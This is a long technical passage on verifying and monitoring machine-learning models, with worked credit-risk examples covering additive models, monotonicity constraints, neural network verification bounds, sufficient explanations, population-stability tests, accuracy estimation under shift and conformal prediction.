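A proof can cover every input in a range, such as all instalments between 41% and 60% of income, whereas tests check only the inputs that somebody runs. A proof needs no data from that range because it works from the model's formula. Some formulas are simple enough for a person to read. For others, developers can build a guarantee into the training, or software can calculate limits on the output.

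### Reading the whole formula

The additive spline model described earlier is one of the generalised additive models, which have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed function such as the log odds. The curves are the whole model, so an analyst can see what it does with any value of a feature, including values that never occurred in the training data.

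*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler model with readable rules had learned from the same kind of data that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. If hospitals had used the prediction to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that made their risk look low. The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

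Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with ten extra terms for pairs of features, to one of the project's datasets. It scored 0.857 on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.846 for random forests. It also learned the asthma pattern, but this time an expert could see the pattern in a single graph and set it to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project had not noticed either pattern.

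The heart rate curve shows the limits of reading a model. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model still had a curve there, and Caruana and colleagues write that it is unclear what risk they would want it to predict. They built their curves from small regression trees, so the values in the gap must have come from patients with rates outside it. If a hospital later began to record normal heart rates, most of its patients would fall in the gap. An analyst could read their scores off the graph but would have no evidence that the scores were right.

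Sparse data cause a milder version of this problem. The predicted risk fell for patients over 100, but Caruana and colleagues suspect this drop is not real, because very few patients were over 95. When they refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the data, the results varied enough at those ages to be consistent with a constant risk. This check is less useful in a range with no data, where all the refitted models may make the same unsupported prediction.

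An additive model still extrapolates when familiar values occur in a new combination. For the household with an income of €2,000 and an instalment of €825, it adds a value from the income curve to one from the instalment curve. Both curves have plenty of data at those points, but adding them assumes that a higher instalment has the same effect at every income. The bank cannot test that assumption for this combination because its records contain no such households. Adding a term for income and instalment together would not help, because its graph would have no data there.

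Large additive models are also hard to read in full. The same researchers' model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### Guaranteeing the direction of an effect

A bank can require during training that the risk score never falls when the instalment rises. This is a monotonicity constraint. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a model f is non-decreasing in feature i if

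f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal.

Decision trees can meet this condition by limiting the predictions in each branch. Suppose a tree splits households by instalment, and the two sides predict risks of 0.1 and 0.3. According to *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020), LightGBM at that time set a limit at the midpoint, so later predictions had to stay at or below 0.2 on the low side and at or above 0.2 on the high side. The paper's own method is less restrictive because it compares only branches that could break the rule. *DISSOLVR* (2026) proves that a sum of monotone trees is also monotone if no tree has a negative weight, so the guarantee extends to boosted trees.

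The guarantee covers every input, including those unlike anything in the training data. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) points out that some methods only encourage monotonicity. For example, a training penalty for violations among past households would not prevent violations among households with larger instalments.

Even a guaranteed constraint does little to limit the size of an effect. If the model gives the household a risk score of 0.30 with an instalment of €780, the score at €825 must be at least 0.30, but it could be 0.31 or 0.95. It could also be exactly 0.30, so a tree ensemble can satisfy the constraint and still stay flat beyond its training range.

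The constraint on the instalment applies only when all other features are equal. If the model also uses the ratio of instalment to income, a higher instalment raises that ratio too, and the score could still fall. To prevent this, the bank would have to constrain both features.

Constraints can still make extrapolation more sensible. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fitted networks to noisy points from a logarithmic curve. Beyond the data, the unconstrained networks' predictions depended mainly on the noise in the last one or two points. The constrained network's predictions never fell, even though the last few points suggested a downward slope. In *R&F-Inventory* (2026), models predicted the audience of advertising campaigns with higher price limits and longer schedules than any in the training data. Models with built-in constraints had smaller errors than those with weak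 constraints or none. Some of this advantage may come from the type of model, because the comparison included ordinary boosted trees, which cannot continue a trend.

An analyst has to use outside knowledge to choose the direction of the constraint. If the relation between a feature and the outcome later reverses, the constraint will keep the model wrong.

### Calculating limits on the output

Formal verification uses software to prove that a model's output has some property for every input in a stated region. Consider a small network with one input:

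f(x) = ReLU(2x − 3) − ReLU(x − 5), for x from 6 to 8.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each part. The first part lies between 9 and 13 and the second between 1 and 3, so their difference must lie between 9 − 3 = 6 and 13 − 1 = 12.

These limits are correct but too wide. Both ReLU units are active throughout the range, so the function simplifies to (2x − 3) − (x − 5) = x + 2, which runs from 8 to 10. The interval method combined the first part's value at x = 8 with the second part's value at x = 6, but x cannot have both values at once.

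A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. Interval bounds are sound because the true output always lies inside them, but they can fail to prove a true property. If the bank asks whether f is always above 6.5, the answer is yes, but a lower limit of 6 is too low to prove it.

Dividing the range into pieces gives tighter limits. For x from 6 to 7 the interval method gives limits of 7 and 10, and for x from 7 to 8 it gives 8 and 11. Together these prove that f is at least 7, which settles the question. With n equal pieces, the combined limits are 8 − 2/n and 10 + 2/n, which approach the exact limits of 8 and 10 as n grows. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a leading program, α,β-CROWN, does this for tens of thousands of pieces at once.

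The program also uses tighter limits that keep track of x. If the input z to a ReLU unit can be anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

Widening the range in the example to 4 ≤ x ≤ 8 allows x − 5 to be negative. The upper line then gives f(x) ≥ 1.25x, and the lower line with λ = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x + 2. These put f(x) between 5 and 10, which are the exact limits, whereas simple intervals give 2 and 13. Setting λ = 0 would raise the upper limit to 13, so the program searches for good values of λ.

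The difference grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the line-based limits inside several networks with simple intervals, the final limits moved by about 4 to 6 in one network and by more than 700 in a deeper one (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

Verification can also check a surrogate over a whole region of inputs. In the example, the surrogate g(x) = x + 2 matches f exactly for x from 6 to 8 and differs from it by at most 1 for x from 4 to 8. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger task of this kind from the annual competition for verification software. A network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the software must prove that the network's output stays within a set margin of a linear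 model throughout a region. A proof would establish the surrogate's fidelity for every input in that region, without sampling any future data.

### How large a model can software verify?

A complete method always reaches an answer given enough time. It may have to check every on/off combination of the uncertain ReLU units, and 50 such units have about 10^15 combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

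The table gives the sizes of some of the networks that the organisers set as tasks in the 2025 competition. The tools did not necessarily prove every property.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within fixed limits |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the range of flight states |
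| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The largest networks had to satisfy properties only for inputs close to a known image, which is of little use for inputs unlike past data. The networks that had a practical purpose and properties covering an entire range of states had at most six inputs. A credit model with 20 features falls between these cases, and the difficulty of proving its properties would depend on its structure and on how wide a region of inputs the proof must cover.

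α,β-CROWN won in 2025, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main part of the competition. It won again in 2026 against 12 other tools, and that year's tasks still included VGG16 and the small vision transformers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated limits for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer and its inputs could change by only 0.01.

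Language models have far more possible inputs than the credit model, which has 10^20. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification requires a more structured set of inputs, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar.

Verification software can also make mistakes. Three of the seven tools in 2025 gave some answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although most of these answers came from a tool that relies on sampling and is not sound. The organisers included a set of false properties, so any "proof" of one would reveal a fault in the tool.

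Rounding causes subtler errors. Many proofs assume that a network computes exactly, but computers round their results, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. A bank should therefore prove its property with a margin, for example that a score stays above 0.52 when the refusal threshold is 0.50.

### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

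An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values are enough to guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take within a stated region. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define it as a set S such that, for every x′ in the region Ω(x) around the input x,

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, then f(x′) has the required property.

For a credit model, the property could be that the model refuses the application, and the region could include every possible application.

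Suppose the bank uses a small decision tree that first splits applicants by whether they are self-employed. The bank refuses employed applicants only if their instalment exceeds 40% of income. It refuses self-employed applicants if their instalment exceeds 40% of income or they have missed a payment. It therefore refuses a self-employed applicant with an instalment of 41% and a missed payment.

| Values held fixed | Could the tree approve the application? |
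|---|---|
| Instalment of 41% | No |
| Self-employed, missed payment | No |
| Self-employed | Yes, with a lower instalment and no missed payment |
| Missed payment | Yes, with a lower instalment and employed status |

The first two rows are abductive explanations. Each is minimal, because removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. The instalment alone is also a minimum explanation, because no other explanation has fewer features.

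The guarantee also applies to future applicants. As long as the bank keeps this tree, it will refuse every applicant with an instalment of 41%, even one whose other details are unlike anything in the past data. SHAP values don't provide this guarantee. The shortest explanation can still be poor advice, however. If this applicant reduced the instalment to 38%, the tree would still refuse the application because of the missed payment.

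Software usually finds such a set by starting with every feature fixed and freeing them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed if freeing it could change the prediction. The resulting set depends on the order. Freeing the instalment first leaves self-employment and the missed payment fixed, while freeing self-employment first and then the missed payment leaves the instalment fixed. Testing each feature separately, with all the others fixed, is not enough, because the tree may approve the application if the instalment and the missed payment both vary, even though neither can change the refusal alone.

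Long explanations are a common problem. Boumazouza and colleagues tested their method on four small image networks. For one that recognises handwritten digits, the average explanation contained 224 of the image's 784 pixels, even though the other pixels could change in brightness by only 0.05. Their explanations were shorter than those from an earlier method for three of the networks, but longer for the fourth. Even for a credit model with only 20 features, an explanation that lists 15 of them would hardly help an applicant.

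Restricting the region can shorten an explanation because there are fewer alternatives to rule out. However, the guarantee then applies to fewer inputs, and for the digit network it covers only images very similar to the original.

The region may also contain impossible inputs, such as an application whose stated ratio does not match its instalment and income. A proof that covers impossible inputs is still valid for the possible ones, but the explanation may have to include extra features to rule out cases that can never occur. Excluding these cases is safe when the rule behind the exclusion is arithmetic, but risky when the rule only describes past data.

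For example, the tree approves an employed applicant with an instalment of 38%. If the region includes every application, the explanation needs both employment and the instalment. If the analyst assumes that no instalment exceeds 40%, as in the bank's past records, employment alone is enough. After the rate rise, the tree refuses an employed applicant with an instalment of 41%. The shorter explanation no longer holds because the proof, although correct, relied on the wrong assumption that instalments would stay at or below 40%.

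Sufficient explanations are easy to find for some simple models but take much more computation for random forests and neural networks, since each step may require a separate verification. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by explaining a smaller version of the network, built so that any sufficient explanation of it is also sufficient for the original. An ordinary surrogate lacks this property, so a guarantee about it may not hold for the model it imitates. An explanation of the smaller network may include features the original doesn't need, which the method removes by gradually restoring detail to the network.

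Boumazouza and colleagues instead use linear bounds to free many features at once. For one traffic-sign network, this took an average of 7.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 185 seconds for the earlier method. Because the bounds are loose, an explanation can include features that an exact method would remove. They also produced explanations for a larger network, a small residual network trained on colour photographs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly extends findings about a model's internal mechanisms from a single input to a bounded region around it.

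### What a proof leaves open

If the bank proves that its model refuses every household whose instalment is between 41% and 60% of income, it knows what the model does in that range, but not whether those households would default. The pneumonia project's logistic regression had a negative weight for asthma, which is enough to prove that it gave every patient with asthma a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. Acting on those predictions could have killed people, even though the proof would have been correct.

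The proof also doesn't show that future households will fall within the stated region. A household that pays 63% of its income is outside that region, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But the bank can check whether a household is within the limits as soon as the application arrives, because it wrote them down.

Retraining also ends the guarantee, unless the training method enforces the property each time. The bank can verify the new model before using it, without waiting for new data. If the software finds a counterexample, the bank will have a specific household to examine. If the software runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

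## What can monitoring show before the true outcomes are known?

After deployment, the bank can test an old explanation as soon as new applications arrive, but it may wait a year to learn whether the model's predictions were right. In the meantime, it can look for unfamiliar inputs, changes in its customers as a group and warning signs in the model's confidence, but it can't observe the model's errors directly.

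### Recognising an unfamiliar input

The simplest check flags any feature value outside its range in the training data, but it would miss the household paying €825 on an income of €2,000. A range check on the ratio of the two would catch it, but someone has to think of that ratio in advance. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and a ratio is only one way to combine a pair.

Measuring the distance to the training data avoids this guesswork. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a measure for environmental maps, where researchers often train a model on samples from a few places and use it to predict a whole continent. They rescale each feature by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the model. They then find the distance d from the new input to the nearest training case and divide it by the average distance between training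 cases:

dissimilarity index = d / (average distance between training cases).

Suppose income and instalment each have an importance weight of 1, with standard deviations of €1,000 and €300. Past households fill the region up to the 40% limit, and the average distance between two of them is 1.7. A new household has an income of €2,000 and an instalment of €1,900. Each value occurs in the records, but the nearest past household is 2.2 away, so the index is 1.3. The household paying €825 is 0.05 from the nearest past household, so its index is 0.03.

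Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold for the index by calculating it for the training cases. They use cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others, and they compare each training case only with cases in other parts. The bank would again have to keep each household's monthly records in the same part. Otherwise the nearest case would usually be the same household a month earlier, and the threshold would be far too low.

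Inputs below the threshold form the "area of applicability", where the model's average error should match its error in cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma tested several thresholds on 972 simulated mapping tasks with random forests. The 95th percentile of the training cases' index worked best, with an average difference of 0.002 between the two errors. Errors were considerably larger outside the area. A later version of the method sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing such models.

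The number of past households in the bank's records affects whether either threshold would flag the household paying €825, because with more records the typical distance between neighbours shrinks and so does the threshold. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training cases within the threshold distance. This is useful because one unusual past household nearby is weak support for a prediction.

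The index can miss important changes because its weights come from the old data. A feature that hardly affected past predictions gets almost no weight, even if it is about to become important. If the central-bank rate never changed during the training period, its standard deviation is zero and the analyst can't rescale it. The bank would probably leave the rate out of the index, and households could then look similar to those in the training data even after a rate rise. A low index also doesn't rule out concept shift.

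The bank can use the same calculation to find customers for whom nobody has checked its explanation, the three-question tree. These customers have a high index when the bank measures their distance to the households on which it tested the tree. The bank can then run the model on similar inputs and immediately check the tree against the model's outputs.

### Detecting a change in the population

Banks also compare their current customers as a group with the customers on whom they built a model. Their most common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, compare with several alternatives. An analyst divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins. If qⱼ is the past share of customers in bin j and pⱼ is the current share, then

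PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial change.

Suppose half of the past customers had an instalment below €800 and half had a larger one, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. The index is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04. The bank would take no action by the usual convention.

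The formula fails when a bin has no past customers. Suppose the bank adds a third bin for instalments above 40% of income. The past shares are 50%, 50% and 0%, and the current ones are 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%. The third bin's term divides by zero, so the index is infinite. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number can change the conclusion. Using 0.01% gives an index of 0.31, which counts as a substantial change, while using 1% gives 0.07, which does not. The bank would learn more by counting the customers in that bin.

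Fixed thresholds also ignore the number of customers. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated samples of 50 customers in ten equally likely bins. Although the population had not changed, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the samples. They also simulated samples of 500 customers from a population that had changed enough to give a true index of 0.1, and 0.03% of these samples reached 0.25. They treat both results as failures of the thresholds. The second seems less serious, because a large sample should give a value close to the true index, and the convention recommends further investigation at 0.1.

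Their alternative starts with the largest change the bank will tolerate in any bin's share, such as 5 percentage points, and adjusts the alarm level to the sample size. If each bin's default rate stays the same, the overall default rate can then change by at most the tolerance times the sum of the bins' default rates. For three bins with default rates of 1%, 3% and 10%, the limit is 0.05 × 14%, or 0.7 percentage points. This limit is more useful to a bank than an index value, but it no longer holds if the default rates within the bins change.

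Standard statistical tests, by contrast, can flag unimportant changes when samples are large. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Du Pisanie and colleagues apply it to a population of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a change this large would rarely occur by chance, but it is too small to matter to most lenders. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

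Both measures usually compare one feature at a time, so they would miss the new correlation in Mougan and colleagues' example. A classifier two-sample test could detect the correlation because it uses all the features together. The analyst labels past customers 0 and current customers 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart and tests it on customers not used in training. If the two groups are the same size, a classifier that cannot tell them apart is right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test customers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a change.

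*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy. If the old and current samples are the same size, a probability of c that a customer comes from the current sample implies that such customers are now c/(1 − c) times as common as before. At a probability of 80%, they are four times as common. The bank can therefore see which kinds of customer have become more common, as well as whether anything has changed.

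### Harmless alarms

A change in the inputs may have no effect on accuracy. If a marketing campaign attracts younger customers and the model predicts their defaults as well as everyone else's, every test above could raise an alarm even though there is no need to replace the model. A much smaller increase in customers whose defaults the model often predicts incorrectly could be more harmful.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore defines a harmful shift by its effect on the model's average loss relative to the original data. But the bank can't calculate that loss until it has outcomes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables of data, explains that the change in accuracy depends on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that inputs alone don't reveal that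 region. The study's test for a change in the inputs raised false alarms on four harmless shifts, including one in credit data.

The same study also required a fall in the model's confidence before raising an alarm. The detector's average rate of correctly raising no alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83, while its detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The change is worthwhile if the model's confidence is reliable, but an overconfident model could suppress alarms that the bank needs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors but also depends on a relationship learned from old outcomes.

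Someone also has to find out why the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the credit records of a whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone now has one more credit enquiry, so a model that links more enquiries to higher risk gives them all a higher risk score, although they are no more likely to default. The predicted risks in this example would be too high, because the same number of enquiries now indicates less risk than it did when the bank built the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues, however, suggest that such changes have no real effect on the model's accuracy.

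### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's predicted probabilities also give an estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model gives five households default probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and the bank predicts default whenever the probability is above 50%. If the probabilities are right, the predictions have a 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 70% chance of being correct. The average, 79%, is the estimated accuracy.

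This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the households given a 20% probability of default do default. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that concept drift damages calibration in a widely used version of the method, confidence-based performance estimation. If households with a predicted risk of 20% start to default 40% of the time, the estimated accuracy does not change. Solozobov notes that the method then typically overestimates performance.

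Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, does not require calibrated probabilities. It takes three steps:

1. Measure accuracy on past cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the model is right about 900 of 1,000 households.
2. Find the confidence level that 900 of those households exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
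3. Count the new households above that level. If 830 of 1,000 exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

The method matches only the totals, so the 900 households above the threshold are not necessarily the 900 that the model got right. Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers under several kinds of shift, including corrupted images and new subgroups within familiar classes. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

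The results may not carry over to a bank's model. Kang and colleagues found that image classifiers often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and this method can use that change. A tree ensemble's predictions are flat beyond the training range, so it could assign the same confidence to a household that pays 60% of its income as to one that pays 40%. The estimated accuracy would then not fall, no matter how many households paying 60% applied.

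### Two worlds with the same inputs

No improvement to these methods can remove the need for an assumption. Suppose a simple model predicts default for every household with a high instalment and repayment for every other household. The bank has outcomes for 1,000 past households:

| Past outcome | High instalment | Low instalment |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 80 | 20 |
| Repaid | 180 | 720 |

The model correctly predicted 80 defaults and 720 repayments, so its accuracy was 80%. In the autumn, 380 of 1,000 new households have a high instalment, up from 260. Their outcomes could follow at least two different patterns.

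In world A, households with the same instalment default as often as before, which is covariate shift. In world B, the overall default rate rises from 10% to 30%, but 80% of defaulters and 20% of other households still have a high instalment. This is label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the mix of inputs within each outcome stays the same.

| Autumn result | World A | World B |
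|---|---|---|
| Defaults with a high instalment | 117 | 240 |
| Defaults with a low instalment | 17 | 60 |
| Correct predictions | 720 | 800 |

Both worlds have the same households, predictions, confidence scores and explanations, so any method that uses only this information and the past data must give the same accuracy estimate in both. The true accuracy is 72% in world A and 80% in world B, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 4 percentage points in one of them. Accuracy could differ by far more between other worlds. Higher accuracy can also come with larger losses, because the model misses 60 defaults in world B and only 17 in world A.

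Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if the past data, the new inputs and the assumed kind of shift are consistent with only one relation between inputs and outcomes. Identifying that relation would also let us work out the best possible model for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

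Either assumption in the example lets the bank estimate the model's accuracy again. Under covariate shift, the bank weights each past household by how much more common such households have become, then calculates the model's weighted accuracy. Under label shift, it weights each past household by how much more common that household's outcome has become, which it can work out from the change in inputs. But the bank can't tell from the autumn inputs which assumption is true, and choosing the wrong one gives a wrong estimate.

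Under covariate shift, reweighting also requires overlap between the old and new inputs. If no past household paid more than 40% of its income, the bank has no outcomes to reweight for a household that pays 41%. The bank could assume that the trend below 40% continues, but then both the model's prediction and the estimate of its accuracy would be extrapolations.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

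Conformal prediction, the method in Lee's study of supply chains, provides a margin of error instead of an estimate of accuracy. For example, a bank with a model that predicts house sale prices could set aside 99 past sales that it did not use for training and calculate the size of the model's error on each one. For 90% coverage, it would use the 90th smallest error as the margin above and below each new prediction. With n sales, it would use the error ranked (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.

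If the new sale comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor model gets wide intervals. But 90% is an average over all houses, so coverage could be much lower for some kinds of house.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A shift usually breaks this condition. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect using 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, intervals designed for 90% coverage contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test cases to shift two features, coverage fell to 82.2%.

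Tibshirani and colleagues correct for the shift by giving each past case a weight w(x), which is how common its inputs are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old data. The bank could estimate these weights with the classifier that distinguishes current customers from past ones. Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift, so they knew the true weights, and using them restored coverage to 90.8%.

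Weighting makes the result less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer cases. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

Suppose 10 of 100 past cases have high instalments, and the share of such cases rises to 40% in the new data. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 4, and each of the other 90 gets 2/3. The effective number of cases is 100²/200, or 50, so the shift leaves the bank with half as much evidence.

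The new input also gets a weight, and if that weight is more than 10% of the total, the interval for 90% coverage becomes infinitely wide. In the same example, the past weights add up to 100, so a new input with a weight of 20 would have about 17% of the total and an infinite interval. Such an interval is useless for valuing a house, but it is appropriate when there is too little evidence. The guarantee for weighted intervals also assumes that every new input lies within the support of the past data (*KMM-CP*, 2026). Reweighting the bank's old cases cannot make them represent households above the 40% limit.

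### Learning from each outcome

If outcomes arrive quickly, the bank can adjust its intervals without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a target error rate α, such as 10%, and use a rate αₜ that changes after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider, while a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over time about one interval in ten misses.

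They prove that after T outcomes the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

however the data change. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit is about 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only over long periods.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the volatility of stock prices, and it did much better than this limit. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, the unadjusted intervals missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept close to 90% coverage. Their main results show four of 12 stocks, chosen because the unadjusted method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the others.

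Long-run coverage doesn't guarantee that each interval is useful. If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which always contains the true value. In principle, the method could reach its target coverage by alternating between infinite intervals and ones that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large γ can cause swings of this kind.

Stock prices provide a new outcome every trading day, but a mortgage lender that waits a year for outcomes would learn nothing from errₜ in the meantime. After the European Central Bank's rate rise in June 2026, the first adjustments based on complete outcomes for new loans might not come until the summer of 2027. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists versions of conformal prediction for other settings, including label shift and time series, but each version requires either suitable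 assumptions or a supply of outcomes.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes a "blind period". Customers usually report card fraud within days or weeks, while the outcome of a medical prediction can take years to become known. A monitoring duty such as the one in the EU's AI Act doesn't shorten this wait.

To test what a bank could detect in the meantime, Solozobov added artificial drift to the transactions that Ozechi used and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of signals that need no labels detected every case of covariate drift and mixed drift, but no concept drift that left the distribution of the features unchanged. The perfect detection rate applies only to the drifts that Solozobov added. The failure on concept drift is unavoidable, because a fraudster who imitates normal purchases can change which transactions are fraudulent without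 changing anything that such a monitor measures.

Partial outcomes can help before the final ones arrive. The bank could compare the rate of missed payments three months into recent loans with the rate at the same age in earlier groups. If the rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the bank has direct evidence of trouble long before anyone formally defaults. It must compare loans of the same age, because counting every loan that has not yet defaulted as a success would make recent lending look safer than it is.

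Some outcomes never become known. If the bank refuses an application, it doesn't find out whether that household would have repaid, so even complete records of its loans can't show how many refusals were mistakes. Similarly, if the bank blocks a suspicious payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

Even after the outcomes are known, having too few of them can also make it hard to tell whether the model has failed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, so the bank should expect five defaults. If the model is right and the defaults are independent, the chance of nine or more is about 6%. A bank that sees nine defaults therefore has a reason to investigate, but not strong evidence that the model has failed.

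### Monitoring in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. It finds that changes in features and predictions are among the properties that organisations monitor most. Only two sources described monitoring concept drift, which is hard to detect without outcomes. Changes in feature attributions also received relatively little attention. Fifteen sources described late or missing outcomes as a problem, and eight offered at least a partial solution.

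Evidence that monitoring works is scarce. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in live use. Of the 45 without a formal evaluation, 42 came from outside the academic literature. Many of the sources were product websites, which rarely publish experiments, so the figures don't show that most monitoring tools fail. But a bank that buys one may find little evidence of how many harmful shifts it would catch.

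Finding the cause of an alarm was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources. Detection is largely automatic, but people still do most of the investigation. Badly chosen thresholds add to their work by producing repeated false alarms, which may lead engineers to start ignoring the warnings.

Naveed and colleagues recommend checking these indirect signals against real outcomes once those outcomes are known. The check should include a sample of cases that raised no alarm. If the bank follows up only the customers its monitor flagged, it can count the false alarms but not the failures the monitor missed.

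## Do changes in explanations warn that a model is failing?

A bank can calculate feature attributions for new customers on the day they apply, long before it learns which of them default. Some monitoring tools compare these attributions with earlier ones and raise an alarm when they differ. Such an alarm would be useful if it went off before the model's errors increased and stayed silent when the model kept working well.

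### Telling old explanations from new ones

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a model's attributions on old and new inputs. To detect it, an analyst calculates SHAP values for new cases and for past cases that the model did not train on, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. This is the classifier two-sample test described earlier, with attributions in place of inputs. The test statistic is the classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random new case higher than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets completely. The classifier's weights also show which features' attributions have changed.

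In one of their examples, a model adds two independent features, f = x1 + x2, and the features then swap ranges. The Shapley values below use the old data as the reference, where x1 averages 0.5 and x2 averages 1.5.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |
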